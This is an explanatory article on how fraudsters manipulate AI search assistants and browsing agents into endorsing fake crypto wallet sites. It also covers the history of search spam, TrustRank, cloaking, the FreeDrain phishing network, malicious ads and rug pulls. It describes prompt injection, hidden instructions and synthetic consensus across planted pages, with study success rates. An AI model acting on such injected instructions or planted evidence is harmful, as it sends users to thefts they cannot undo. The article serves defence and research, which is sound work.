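# How fraudsters steer AI search assistants and browsing agents, and which provenance defences work

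## How an assistant turns web pages into an answer, and where a fraudster can intervene

A search assistant is an AI system that retrieves web pages and writes one answer from them, usually with citations. Examples include ChatGPT's web search, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity. A browsing agent can also open pages, fill in forms, install software or pay on the user's behalf. Both rely on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers from documents that the system fetches when the user asks a question. Those documents come from the open web, where anyone can publish. Fraudsters have long used black-hat search engine optimization (SEO) to raise a page's search rank by means that search engines forbid, such as link spam, hacked sites and cloaking (showing a search engine one page and visitors another). Generative engine optimization (GEO) is the newer practice of writing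 and placing web content so that AI assistants retrieve, cite or recommend it. Much of GEO is ordinary marketing, but fraudsters can use the same techniques.

Cryptocurrency shows the stakes most plainly. A wallet is an app or device that holds the secret keys a person needs to spend their coins. Most wallets back up those keys as a seed phrase, usually 12 or 24 words long, and anyone who learns the words can rebuild the wallet on another machine and empty it. A token is a unit of value issued on an existing blockchain, the shared ledger that records who owns what. Issuers typically create tokens with a smart contract, a program on the blockchain that runs whenever someone sends it a suitable transaction. Many tokens trade through a liquidity pool, a smart contract that holds reserves of two tokens so that people can swap one for the other without finding a seller. If the creators withdraw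 those reserves, the remaining holders may have nobody to sell to. Payments are also irreversible in practice, because no bank or card company can undo a transfer once the network has confirmed it, although the issuers of some tokens can freeze them.

### One question, step by step

Suppose a user asks a search assistant for the official site of a crypto wallet. A wrong answer could send them to a copy of the site that prompts them for their seed phrase. Such pages have appeared in ordinary search results for years.

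The assistant first decides whether to search. If it does, it rarely searches for the user's own words. According to OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT typically rewrites the question into one or more targeted queries for outside search providers, then may send narrower ones after reviewing the first results. *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recorded the data behind more than 4,000 ChatGPT answers between March and July 2026. With the GPT-5.5 Instant setting, ChatGPT averaged 1.45 queries per answer, and no query in 1,600 runs matched the user's question exactly. About 70% of its runs on Chinese questions searched only in English. The slower GPT-5.4 Thinking setting averaged nearly 12 queries over about three rounds, and more than half of its later queries restricted the search to a named site.

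A fraudster therefore has to rank for queries that the user never typed, which takes some guesswork for most topics. A request for an official site probably takes less, since any sensible rewrite will contain the wallet's name. Jiang and colleagues excluded questions that target a destination, as this one does, so their figures describe the general process, not the wallet case.

The rewritten query goes to a search index, the stored record of the web from which a search engine draws its results. Google tells site owners that its AI answers use its ordinary index and core ranking systems, and can include only indexed pages that are eligible to appear with a snippet. OpenAI may send searches from its Enterprise and Edu customers to Microsoft's Bing. A fake wallet page that a fraudster has already pushed up the ordinary search results is therefore more likely to reach an assistant too.

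A fraudster can also publish the page on someone else's domain. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested 22 publishing platforms linked to domains that AI search services cite. On 15 of them, a newcomer faced low or medium barriers both to opening an account and to posting. They use the term "citation–governance gap" for cases where an assistant keeps citing a domain while a separate company decides who may post there.

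Ranking can widen that gap. The search engine orders its results, and the assistant may reorder them for relevance and credibility. For *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, Luo and Chen (2026) collected search results for 225 products, mostly to test Chinese-language recommendations. They sorted the pages by who could write them. User-generated pages, such as forum posts and self-published articles, ranked first for 52.4% of the queries. Such a page ranks on its host's reputation, even though the host's editors may never have reviewed it.

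The model then receives much less than a person sees in a browser. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) describe a set-up in which each result consists of an address, a title, a snippet (the short summary under a search result) and, when available, the page's text. Around 30% of the genuine results they stored offered only a snippet, because paywalls and anti-scraping measures blocked the page's text. A site owner can supply the description that becomes the snippet, so the snippet can name a fraudulent product while the page stays neutral. A model that never opens the page can't detect the difference.

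Other systems split searching from reading. In *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) at first showed their agents only titles, addresses and timestamps, and the agents had to choose which pages to open. Here a fake wallet page has to get the agent to click on it, much as it would a person.

When the system fetches a page, its extraction software may pick up text that the browser never displays. Browsing agents have more ways to read a page. Google lists screenshots, the page's underlying structure and the accessibility tree, an outline of the page that screen readers also use. Wherever any of these versions differs from the visible page, a fraudster can place material meant only for the machine.

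The model then writes its answer, a step called synthesis, and attaches citations. For GPT-5.5 Instant, Jiang and colleagues counted about 23 main candidate pages per answer and 6.5 cited pages, including supporting pages that the user may not see listed separately. Cited pages tended to have longer snippets. Of the cited snippets, 16.9% had at least 500 characters, against 1.9% of the uncited ones. This is only a correlation, so padding a snippet may not help a fraudster. The selection also changes from run to run. Across 20 repetitions of the same question, 44.5% of the candidate addresses appeared only once, so a tester learns little from asking about the wallet once and getting the right site.

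An assistant endorses a planted claim or site by presenting it as trustworthy. A citation is weaker than an endorsement, because an assistant might cite a fake wallet page to warn against it. It might also name the fake address as the official one and cite a different page that makes the same claim. OpenAI warns that citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect and advises users to open them.

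A search assistant stops there and leaves the user to decide what to do, but a browsing agent can take the next step itself. Everyday examples are still modest. ChatGPT can, with permission, fill in a user's name and email address when booking a restaurant table, and it sends the user to OpenTable if the booking needs a credit card. With a wallet, the equivalent step would be installing the program or entering the seed phrase, and the user may have no later chance to catch the mistake.

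### Three ways to get the wrong address

The assistant can give a fraudulent address for three quite different reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

The model may invent the address. *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*, published by the security company Netcraft in 2025, describes a test in which researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models where to log in to 50 brands. Of the 97 domains the models gave, 64 belonged to the right brand, five belonged to unrelated businesses, and 28 were unregistered, parked or otherwise inactive. A fraudster can buy an unregistered domain and wait for the model to send visitors there.

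Unit 42's *Phantom Squatting*, a June 2026 report from the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, covers a far larger set of 2.1 million addresses, which two small models released in 2025 generated for 913 brands. About 37% of the addresses did not exist, and security databases flagged 0.61% as malicious. The researchers wrote prompts to provoke invented addresses, so the 37% figure does not show how often models invent them in everyday use. Half of the nonexistent addresses were made-up pages on real domains, which an outsider cannot register. Still, in one case an attacker registered a domain 23 days after the researchers' models had produced it and used it for a phishing site.

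Searching the web should reduce this problem, since the model can copy an address from a page instead of composing one. But it also means that the people who write those pages can influence the answer. One way they can do this is prompt injection, which means putting instructions to the model in a page it retrieves, for instance to recommend a certain wallet whatever the user asked. The attack works when the model gives a stranger's text the same authority as instructions from the user or the developer.

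The remaining possibility is that the model takes false evidence as true. The planted page might be a review or forum reply that mentions a false address for the wallet's official site, without giving the model any instructions. The model does what the user asked and reports its sources accurately, but the user still loses the money. Netcraft found something of this kind in a live answer from Perplexity, which put a fake Wells Fargo login page at the top. The page existed on Google's free site builder, so invented addresses don't explain the error.

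Chen and colleagues compared instructions with false evidence under the same conditions, using 13 models and questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. Instructions hidden in invisible parts of a page led the models to recommend the attacker's product in 0.3% of cases on average. Pseudo-facts hidden in the same places succeeded in 2.4%. Synthetic consensus, in which several pages controlled by one party appear to agree independently, succeeded in 24.8%. In this test, it consisted of three search results that seemed to come from different kinds of source.

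These figures cover only product recommendations and one set of hidden instructions, so they do little to show that agents that can spend money are safe from prompt injection. They are still a strong reason to concentrate on false evidence. A filter that looks for suspicious commands won't catch a page that merely states the wrong address.

### From a fooled model to a loss

For the user to lose money through a planted page, several things have to happen in turn. The system retrieves the page, the model reads it, the answer endorses the fraudulent site, and the user or agent acts on the answer. The probability of harm from one question is the product of the four steps, each conditional on the steps before it:

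P(harm) = P(retrieved) × P(read, if retrieved) × P(endorsed, if read) × P(acted on, if endorsed)

Here is an illustration with invented round numbers. Say the system retrieves a fraudulent page for 2% of questions about the wallet, the model reads half of those pages, the answer endorses 30% of what the model has read, and 10% of users follow the advice. Then:

0.02 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.0003

That comes to 300 losses per million questions. A laboratory study of the third step would report a success rate of 30%, a thousand times the overall risk. It is just as easy to underestimate the risk. Suppose the wallet is new and its name is a data void, a query for which few reliable pages exist, so the system retrieves a fraudulent page 40% of the time. The study would still report 30%, but losses would rise to 6,000 per million questions.

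Most of the controlled experiments measure something close to that third step. Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker's page has already reached the search results. Luo and Chen alter pages inside a fixed set of results. Bi and colleagues count failures only among runs where the agent saw the planted brand. They also record whether the agent provisionally accepted the claim, checked it elsewhere and rejected it before answering. A single endorsement rate would not show these reversals.

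Liu and colleagues tested an earlier step in the chain, publishing. They invented a concept, posted articles about it, and found that 8 of 10 AI search services cited the articles within seven days. The concept had not appeared on the web before, which made it a nearly pure data void, and a service can cite an article without endorsing it. None of these experiments followed a real user to a payment.

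The formula can combine a retrieval rate from one study with an endorsement rate from another only if both rates describe the same sort of page. Experimenters often place well-made pages in the top few results, whereas the fraudulent pages that real systems retrieve may be cruder or rank lower. The steps also affect one another. For example, a fraudster who gets three pages retrieved instead of one probably also raises the chance of endorsement.

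The formula leaves out answers that the model gives from memory. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (Tannenbaum, 2026), a preprint from a company that measures how often AI answers mention brands, includes them by adding two terms. The first is the probability that the system searches, multiplied by the chance that its answer then includes the name. The second is the probability that it does not search, multiplied by the chance that the model produces the name anyway. In fraud, many invented addresses belong in the second term, which cleaning up the search results would not change.

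### What provenance means

Provenance is evidence about where a source comes from, as distinct from what it says. It covers who published the source, who controls it, how old it is, and whether it is independent of the other sources. The wallet question is largely about provenance, because a fake site can copy the real one word for word and the user needs to know which address the wallet's makers control.

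The publisher of a page and the person who controls its text can be different. On a forum, an account holder writes the text, which benefits from the reputation of the company that owns the domain. On a hacked site, the named publisher may not know that the page exists. Registration records help identify who controls a site. Unit 42 compares a domain's registrar, nameservers and registered owner with those of the genuine brand. It attributed two fake betting sites to one actor partly because someone had registered both through the same registrar within 18 minutes of each other.

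The age of a domain or wallet is useful but easy to misread. A newly registered domain has no history, so it will not yet appear on a blocklist, a list of known malicious addresses that software checks before opening or showing a link. A legitimate new wallet has no history either, so a lack of history doesn't prove fraud. An old domain can also change hands. One of the fraudulent bank addresses that Unit 42 detected had been registered before.

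Sources that agree are independent if they reached their claim separately. Ten articles that copy one press release amount to one source, and so do ten articles by one fraudster. Chen and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often as the number of distinct supporting sources grew, while repeating the same source made no difference. The models apparently responded to variety among sources, which a fraudster can easily fake. The addresses, titles, snippets and text of several reviews seldom reveal that one person wrote them all.

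## Search spam and the first attempts to rank pages by trust, 1998–2025

Search engines had to deal with false agreement long before AI assistants did. In 1998 Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, and two colleagues at Stanford described PageRank, an algorithm that treats a link from one page to another as evidence that the second page is important. Links from important pages count for more. That makes the definition circular, so a computer starts with rough scores and repeats the same update until they settle. If the web has N pages, the score of page p is:

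r(p) = α × Σ [r(q) / number of links on q] + (1 − α) / N

The sum runs over every page q that links to p, and each of those pages splits its score equally among the pages it links to. The constant α, usually 0.85, shrinks the score at each step. The last term adds the same small amount to every page's score, even if no other page links to it.

That last term makes link farms effective. A link farm is a set of pages created mainly to raise the rank of other pages. A page that nobody links to still has a score of 0.15/N, and if its only link goes to the spammer's target, it passes on 85% of that, or 0.1275/N. The formula doesn't account for who owns the pages, so a spammer who creates a thousand of them can raise the target's score from 0.15/N to 127.65/N, an increase of about 850 times.

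Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, measured how common spam was among sites with different PageRank scores. They ranked 31 million sites that the AltaVista search engine had indexed by August 2003, then divided the list into 20 groups with equal total PageRank. The first group contained the 86 highest-ranked sites, and the second contained the next 665. Almost 20% of the usable sites they sampled from the second group were spam, rising to 50% in the ninth and tenth groups.

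### TrustRank: starting from pages that a person has checked

Their remedy rests on an observation about links. Good pages seldom link to bad ones, although bad pages often link to good ones. So a person checks a small set of seed pages, and trust then flows outward along the links from the pages that pass. The update is:

t = αTt + (1 − α)d

Here t is the list of trust scores, one per page, and T is a table of links that divides each page's trust equally among the pages it links to. The list d holds the seeds. If the person has approved k pages, each gets 1/k and every other page gets zero. PageRank uses the same equation, except that its d gives every page 1/N. With TrustRank, the thousand new pages of a link farm start with no trust and have none to pass on, unless some trusted page links to them.

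Suppose a university library is the only seed in a web of four pages. It links to a hospital's drug information page and to a patients' charity, and both link back. The fourth page, an unlicensed pharmacy, links to the library, but none of the other three link to it. With α at 0.85, the pharmacy's score is zero, however many pages its owner creates.

Now an attacker breaks into the hospital's site and adds a link to the pharmacy. The hospital page now has two links, so the pharmacy receives half of the hospital's trust multiplied by α, or 0.85 × 0.209 / 2 = 0.089. If the attacker breaks into the library's site instead, the pharmacy receives even more trust.

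| Page | Before any attack | After a break-in at the hospital | After a break-in at the library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library (seed) | 0.541 | 0.492 | 0.541 |
| Hospital | 0.230 | 0.209 | 0.153 |
| Charity | 0.230 | 0.209 | 0.153 |
| Pharmacy | 0 | 0.089 | 0.153 |

In the last column, the pharmacy has the same score as the hospital and the charity. The hospital's and charity's scores have also fallen, though neither did anything wrong.

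Gyöngyi and colleagues acknowledged this problem. In their example of seven web pages, a single link from a good page gave a spam page a trust score of 0.13, slightly higher than the score of one of the good pages. Another good page scored zero because it was not a seed and no page linked to it. The researchers also described ways to get a link from a good page without breaking into a site, such as posting on an unmoderated message board, or publishing something useful and hiding spam links in it.

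To choose the seeds, the researchers first looked for sites from which following links would reach much of the web. Many sites at the top of that list were spam, partly because some spammers had copied the entire Open Directory, a large hand-compiled catalogue of websites. The researchers removed every site that no major directory listed, checked 1,250 of the rest and kept 178. Each seed had to be free of spam and have an identifiable authority, such as a government body, university or company, in control of its contents.

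On a sample of 748 usable sites, TrustRank worked well at the top of its ranking. Its five highest groups contained virtually no spam, and spam sites from PageRank's second group fell seven groups on average, while most good sites stayed about where they were. TrustRank helped much less further down. Of the sites in its top ten groups, 86% were good, against 82% in the whole sample. More than 13 million sites had no incoming links, so TrustRank gave them a score of zero. One of the researchers judged which sites were spam, and the researchers acknowledged that this could bias the results.

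A high TrustRank score was therefore fairly good evidence in a site's favour, but a low one was little evidence either way. This is a problem for the honest new wallet in the earlier example, which has few links for the same reason a fraudulent one does. Researchers face the same problem when they try to weight sources in AI retrieval.

### Hacked sites with several faces

TrustRank makes it harder to profit from new pages, but a fraudster can take over a page that already has a reputation. By 2010 this was common in the online drug trade. An attacker breaks into a legitimate site, often through outdated blogging software, and changes what its server sends to different visitors. A search engine's crawler, the program that collects pages for the index, gets text full of popular search terms and links to other hacked sites. The server redirects people who click on the search result to the scam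 and shows everyone else the original page.

The last group includes the site's owner, who may not know that anything is wrong. Researchers call this use of cloaking a search-redirection attack. The hacked page serves as a doorway. It may send visitors to the final shop through a traffic broker, a site that collects visitors from many doorways and passes them to whichever shops pay.

Cloaking also changed as search engines got better at detecting it. *Search + Seizure* (Wang, Der and colleagues, 2014), a study of counterfeit luxury goods, describes doorways that often send the crawler and the user the same code. When a browser runs the code, a counterfeit shop covers the whole window, but a crawler that doesn't run it gets only the page underneath. To catch this, a search engine has to load each page in a full browser, which takes a lot of computing across the whole web. The version of a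 page that an AI assistant fetches may also depend on how the attacker's code classifies the assistant.

### How long the poisoned results lasted

Leontiadis, Moore and Christin (2011), in *Measuring and Analyzing Search-Redirection Attacks in the Illicit Online Prescription Drug Trade*, ran 218 drug-related queries on Google every day from April 2010 to February 2011, except for a gap of a few weeks. They collected up to 64 results for each query, and a crawler posing as an ordinary search user followed the links. During the first six months, 32% of the distinct addresses redirected visitors to pharmacies. Another 30% were blogs and forums where someone had posted pharmacy advertising, and only nine legitimate pharmacies appeared in the results.

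The researchers measured a hacked site's lifetime from the first to the last day on which it appeared in search results and redirected visitors. A lifetime could therefore end because the owner repaired the site or because Google dropped it. The median lifetime was 47 days, and 16% of the sites lasted the full 192 days of the study.

Reputable sites lasted longest. The median was 113 days for .edu domains, which mostly belong to American universities, and 153 days for sites with a PageRank of 7 or more on the public scale from 0 to 10, compared with 17 days for sites with a PageRank of zero. In a statistical model that included both factors, each mattered separately. University sites made up 6% of the hacked domains but 35% of their total impact, measured by how often and how high a site appeared in the results. Universities are the kind of institution that TrustRank's designers favoured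 as seeds.

About 95% of the hacked sites were on none of the three blocklists the researchers checked, which came from Google, Spamhaus and McAfee. The lists had better coverage of the pharmacies that the redirects led to, with over two thirds appearing on at least one. A tool that checks only the address in the search result would therefore miss most of these attacks, and following the redirects would improve its chances.

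Pharmacy customers are an imperfect stand-in for fraud victims, because many of them wanted to buy drugs without a prescription. The same team partly addressed this problem in *A Nearly Four-Year Longitudinal Study of Search-Engine Poisoning* (Leontiadis, Moore and Christin, 2014), which extended the record to September 2013. They separated queries with an apparently illicit purpose from harmless ones, such as a question about the side effects of Prozac. Redirecting pages were the largest category for both kinds of query.

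Redirecting pages grew from around 30% of the results in late 2010 to nearly 60% in late 2012, then declined. Site owners and search engines got faster at removing them. The median lifetime of an infection fell from around 30 days in 2010 to around 15 by late 2013, although the monthly figures varied considerably. Attackers made up for this by hacking more sites, and the number of infected hosts per 100 results rose from about one to nearly four before falling somewhat. Still, 17% of the 26,673 infections the researchers tracked lasted at least six months, and 459 lasted at least two years.

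An attacker does not need a huge network to get these results. In *Juice*, Wang, Savage and Voelker (2013) infiltrated a botnet, a group of hacked machines under one operator's control, that was used to manipulate Google. Over the nine months they followed it, the network averaged 695 active sites, while email spam botnets had tens or hundreds of thousands of machines. It could still manipulate rankings for thousands of search terms within 24 hours. Between April and June 2011, it appears to have been the main source of poisoned results for trending searches on Google.

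The operator did not have to maintain the network carefully. Weeks after hundreds of sites had dropped out of it, the operator's other sites still linked to nearly all of them, although those links did nothing for the scams. Wang, Savage and Voelker took the network's stability as a sign that defenders were putting little pressure on it.

Other studies found the same pattern outside the drug trade. *deSEO* (John, Yu and colleagues, 2011) analysed one malware attack that used more than 5,000 web domains and drew over 81,000 visits. *The E-Commerce Market for “Lemons”* (Wadleigh, Drew and Moore) examined results from 225 queries about 25 brands, run between January and August 2014, and estimated that 32% led to shops selling fakes.

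### What defenders tried

Wang, Savage and Voelker contacted nearly 70 owners of sites in the botnet, but only seven sites later removed the malicious code. Some owners may not have known how.

Changes to ranking had only a temporary effect. When Google introduced an update against low-quality pages in February 2011, Leontiadis and colleagues found that redirecting results fell by 2.3% over the following month. By June, the share of such results was 15.5% higher than in April. Google then began withholding users' search terms from the sites they clicked on. Redirecting results kept increasing, even though attackers' code had relied on those terms to decide whom to redirect. Google had announced the change in advance to help honest site owners, which also gave attackers time to prepare.

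The 2013 decline in redirects came after Firefox, Safari and Chrome had switched to encrypted search by default, which hid most desktop users' search terms from the sites they visited. The researchers thought this a plausible cause but did not claim to have shown it. Part of the problem seems to have moved to direct links to unlicensed pharmacies, which became more common as redirects became rarer.

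In 2010 Google started to mark some results with the words "This site may be hacked". But according to *Search + Seizure*, it typically labelled only a site's home page, while the doorway was often a page deeper inside the site. Users could also click straight through to labelled sites, whereas Google put a full-page warning in front of sites it believed carried malware.

Luxury brand owners could also get a court order to seize a shop's domain. *Search + Seizure* tested how well these seizures and the search engines' measures worked, using search results collected for 16 groups of products over eight months. It found 27,008 doorways leading to 7,484 shops and traced the activity to 52 campaigns. It also estimated sales by comparing the order numbers from orders the researchers placed at different times. It concluded that the existing interventions had limited impact.

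Part of the reason is that a new domain cost a few dollars, while the legal work to seize one could cost 50 to 100 times as much. A fraudster could get a new domain into the rankings within a day, but a brand owner had to find the shop, file a claim and wait days or weeks for a judge to take it up. Lawyers therefore tended to seize domains in large batches rather than respond to each new shop as it appeared. They mostly left the doorways alone because these often belonged to innocent third parties, so a campaign could point its existing doorways at a replacement shop.

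Governments seized domains on a similar scale. Hogan Lovells' *Domain name seizures by authorities on the rise* (2014) reports that Operation In Our Sites, a US-led campaign against counterfeits and piracy, seized 2,550 domains between its launch in 2010 and early 2014. That is about a third of the number of shops that *Search + Seizure* found in eight months.

The most promising targets were further along the chain, where fewer businesses handled more of the traffic. In the 2014 pharmacy study, among sites that lasted at least two days, the median lifetime was 34 days for hacked sites, 59 for the shops and 86 for the traffic brokers, on whom many of the shops depended. Only seven hosting networks carried more than ten brokers a day. When one American cloud provider seemingly shut its brokers down in 2013, some of them moved to a network in the Netherlands. Leontiadis and colleagues recommended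 that hosting companies act together and that search engines remove the poisoned results at the same time, but they had no such joint effort to measure.

Cutting off the money may have worked better. The botnet in *Juice* was most active while it could send people to fake antivirus programs, which pretend to find a virus and charge to remove it. After that business suffered a large setback, the operator tried several less profitable scams but never returned to the same level of activity. This is only one operator's history, so it isn't conclusive. The pharmacies were also vulnerable to this approach, because 94 of the 150 that Leontiadis and colleagues visited for their first study sent buyers to one of just 21 payment sites. Cryptocurrency thieves often need no such intermediary, because victims send them the money directly.

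### Borrowed search pages and unused keywords

Later research describes ways to manipulate search results without breaking into a site or building many links. One method, described in a 2024 USENIX Security paper, abuses the search boxes that many sites provide for their own content. When someone searches for a phrase, the site may create a results page that repeats it, even if there are no matches. If a search engine indexes that page, the spammer's words appear under a reputable domain. Fraudsters can also exploit the reputation of free website builders by hosting pages on them, as the FreeDrain network did to target cryptocurrency users.

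A site's owner can fix this abuse more easily than a break-in, by asking search engines not to index internal results pages. It is harder for a ranking system to interpret, because the domain, its age and its links are genuine, nobody has tampered with the server, and only the few words that a stranger typed are false. A trust score for the whole domain can't separate those words from the rest of the site. The same difficulty arose in 2004, when the TrustRank test excluded 22 hosts of personal web pages because too many different people wrote the contents.

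Spammers changed how they reached people more than they changed what they sold. *GEOHUNTER* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed earlier measurements of Chinese search spam and found that ordinary commerce accounted for at most a fifth of the promoted content. Most of the rest was gambling, counterfeit goods and unlicensed pharmacies.

In NOKEScam, the subject of a 2025 USENIX Security paper, the scammer avoids competing with other pages by picking a keyword that nobody else uses, such as an invented name for an investment platform, and publishing pages about it. The victim has to learn the keyword somewhere, perhaps from a message or a chat group. A search for it then brings up the scammer's pages, which the victim may take as independent confirmation of what the scammer said.

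Fraudsters used link farms and hacked university websites to outrank legitimate pages, and TrustRank was meant to move the legitimate pages back to the top. But a fraudster who invents a keyword creates a data void, where there may be no legitimate page to promote. In that case, reordering the results won't help the victim, and the search engine would have to show a warning or return nothing.

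## Search lures and fraudulent tokens in cryptocurrency, 2017–2026

Fraudsters have got their own pages into the top search results for questions such as how to check a wallet's balance, without hacking the sites that host those pages. These searches aren't data voids, because the wallet's maker has usually published a good answer. A visitor who trusts a fraudulent page can lose everything in the wallet within minutes.

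### FreeDrain

On 12 May 2024, someone who had just lost about 8 bitcoin, then worth around $500,000, wrote to the internet intelligence company Validin. While trying to check their balance, they had clicked on a highly ranked search result and entered their seed phrase on a fake site. Validin investigated with SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne. Hegel, Kinion and Madabushi published the results in May 2025 as *FreeDrain Unmasked*. FreeDrain was their name for the phishing network.

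The theft starts with a query such as "Trezor wallet balance". Trezor makes hardware wallets, small devices that hold a user's keys. Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo all returned malicious results for this query, often within the first few pages of results. These led to lure pages, harmless-looking pages that rank in search and send visitors to a fraudulent site. Most lure pages used free subdomains of reputable publishing services such as GitBook, Webflow and GitHub.

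A typical lure page shows a large screenshot of the real wallet's interface, with a few lines of help text underneath. Some of this text claims to teach readers how to avoid phishing. The operators seem to have written much of it with a language model, since some pages still contained the words "4o mini", probably a reference to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. A visitor who clicks on the screenshot may pass through up to five intermediate sites before reaching a near-perfect copy of the wallet's site, which asks for the seed phrase. Some of the copies had a live chat, where a person reassured hesitant victims.

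To get the lure pages indexed and ranked, the operators posted links to them in the comment sections of neglected websites. One old photo album page at a Korean university had 26,000 comments, nearly all containing spam links. This works much like a link farm, except that the spammer doesn't have to own the linking pages. The researchers did not separate the effect of these links from that of the hosts' reputation.

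The operators also usually waited weeks or months after publication to add the malicious redirects, which probably helped the pages build trust and avoid removal. Even then, a click sometimes led to the genuine wallet site or to a dead address. A reviewer who visited once could easily conclude that the page was safe, as could an assistant that read only the help text, because the danger was in the link's destination.

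To measure the network, the researchers ran 700 variants of wallet queries every day for four months and collected up to 40 pages of results for each query on each search engine. They found more than 200,000 distinct web addresses on at least a dozen publishing platforms and, after filtering, identified over 38,000 FreeDrain subdomains. This count of lures doesn't show how many people reached them, and few users look as far as the fortieth page of results.

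The pages were difficult to group by their text, which included 46 ways of writing "Trezor" alone, some with look-alike letters or invisible spaces. The redirecting sites varied much less, so the researchers connected the pages by following their links. These sites belonged to a larger network of thousands of domains, which other criminals may rent. Traffic brokers played a similar role in the online drug trade.

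FreeDrain had been active since at least 2022 and was still running when the report came out. Publication times on Webflow matched weekday office hours in Indian Standard Time, with a midday break. Few hosts had a simple way to report a page, and most failed to spot the operation themselves, although it reused templates and naming patterns across many subdomains.

### Search advertisements

Fraudsters can also pay to appear above the ordinary results. In 2021, Check Point Research's *CPR alerts crypto wallet users of massive search engine phishing campaign* estimated that one such campaign had stolen at least half a million dollars. It advised users to pick the first result that wasn't an advertisement. That advice is no longer enough, as FreeDrain shows.

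Security Alliance (SEAL), a cryptocurrency security nonprofit, saw a sharp increase in malicious Google ads in March 2026. Its *Malicious Google Ads targeting crypto* lists 356 blocked entries, nearly all from the second half of that month, though some pages appear more than once. All the entries used Google's free site builder, so the address in the ad began with sites.google.com. About 41% impersonated Uniswap, a token exchange, and 31% impersonated Morpho, a lending service.

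The advertisers used hacked accounts or verified accounts bought on criminal markets. The outer page on Google's domain was harmless but loaded the fake exchange from another server in a frame, so Google's automated review may have checked only the outer page. One campaign redirected visitors to Wikipedia's article on Google if they came from a country it wasn't targeting or had their browser's developer tools open. Fraudsters can buy this kind of cloaking as a service. *1Campaign* (Kelley, 2026) describes a commercial platform that gets phishing ads past Google's screening and filters out security researchers.

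Many of the fake sites carried a drainer, a program that prompts the user to approve a transaction handing over the wallet's contents. The victim never has to reveal the seed phrase. Drainer developers supply the software in return for 20% of what it steals.

Security Alliance confirmed losses of $810,929 between 13 and 30 March. Three thefts, all through fake Uniswap pages, made up about four fifths of that. Other victims blamed ads for another $463,330 but could not provide a link. The true total is probably higher, since Security Alliance can connect a loss to an ad only when the victim comes forward with evidence.

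An ad often had its first victim within minutes of going online. When Security Alliance blocked a page, some attackers' systems detected this and automatically launched a new ad with a new page. Google suspended the advertiser accounts named in the report, but the problem continued. The Block's *Google ad phishing scam drains $550,000 from Hyperliquid user, security specialist says* (2026) reports that in August the co-founder of an asset recovery firm blamed a Google ad for another large theft. The Block had reported on the same tactic in 2020.

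A search assistant that takes its results from the ordinary index may never see these ads, but a browsing agent that opens a normal results page could. The Google address might make the ads look safer than they are.

### How a rug pull works

A user can lose money on a fraudulent token even after reaching the right exchange and buying exactly the token they asked for. In a rug pull, a token's creators withdraw the money that backs it and leave buyers with worthless tokens. This is easy on a decentralised exchange, a set of smart contracts that lets anyone list a token and open a liquidity pool for it. Uniswap is the best-known example on the Ethereum blockchain, and PancakeSwap is its counterpart on BNB Smart Chain, where transactions are cheaper.

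Suppose a scammer creates a million tokens and puts them all into a pool with 10 ether (ETH), Ethereum's own currency. Version 2 of Uniswap, which most of the research covers, sets prices by keeping the product of the two reserves constant:

x × y = k

Here x is the amount of ETH in the pool and y is the number of tokens, so k is 10 × 1,000,000 = 10,000,000. A buyer adds ETH and takes out just enough tokens to keep k the same, so every purchase raises the price. The following figures ignore the exchange's 0.3% trading fee.

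| Step | ETH in pool | Tokens in pool | Price per token in ETH |
|---|---|---|---|
| The creator opens the pool | 10 | 1,000,000 | 0.00001 |
| The creator's second wallet buys with 10 ETH | 20 | 500,000 | 0.00004 |
| Outsiders buy with 5 ETH | 25 | 400,000 | 0.0000625 |
| The creator withdraws the reserves | 0 | 0 | none |

The price has quadrupled before any outsider arrives. The outsiders then pay 5 ETH for 100,000 tokens, which seem to be worth 6.25 ETH at the new price. Once the creator empties the pool, the outsiders have nowhere to sell their tokens. The creator has put in 20 ETH through two wallets and taken out 25, so the profit is the 5 ETH that the outsiders paid.

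The creator can withdraw the reserves because the pool gives anyone who deposits money a receipt for their share, called an LP token. An honest project can destroy its LP tokens or lock them for a time, so buyers know it can't empty the pool.

The second wallet's purchase is wash trading, in which one party trades with itself to create the appearance of demand. It costs very little here because the 10 ETH goes into a pool that the creator controls, and the trading fee goes to the creator, as the pool's only depositor. The creator still pays the blockchain's transaction fees, and the main risk is that an outsider sells at the inflated price before the creator withdraws.

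In November 2020 a well-known developer announced a project called Deriswap, and a scammer quickly listed a fake token under that name. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Trade or Trick?*, found that in less than 20 minutes the scammer put 70 ETH into the token's liquidity pool, took out 161.7 ETH and made roughly 90 ETH after costs.

Most rug pulls earn far less. *Token Spammers, Rug Pulls, and SniperBots* (Cernera, La Morgia and colleagues, 2022) describes a pool on BNB Smart Chain whose creator deposited 20 BNB, the chain's own currency, and withdrew 22.67 BNB two hours later, for a profit of about $958. The same address created 17,936 tokens. A simple rug pull cost about $10 in fees on BNB Smart Chain and $400 on Ethereum, so a scammer could afford many failures. Only 39% of the rug pulls on BNB Smart Chain made money, compared with 62% on Ethereum.

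Some of the buyers were bots rather than people assessing the token. Cernera and colleagues identified 130 addresses on BNB Smart Chain that appeared to belong to sniper bots, programs that buy new tokens within seconds of listing. These bots had bought tokens in 86.5% of the scam pools, so a burst of early purchases may mean only that the token is new.

Scammers can also profit without withdrawing the reserves. In a pump-and-dump, they keep back some of the tokens and sell them once the price has risen. On Ethereum, they can write the token's contract so that only they can sell. Xia and colleagues found 373 contracts with such restrictions.

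### What the prevalence figures count

Xia and colleagues flagged as fraudulent 10,920 (50%) of the 21,778 tokens listed on Uniswap version 2 between May and December 2020. They first identified 4,017 tokens that had copied an established token's name or symbol, and 31 that the blockchain data site Etherscan had marked as scams. They then added 2,448 tokens linked to the same creators. A classifier trained on trading patterns flagged 11,182 more, of which the researchers kept the 3,750 whose names gave further evidence of fraud. Another search for tokens from the same creators found the rest.

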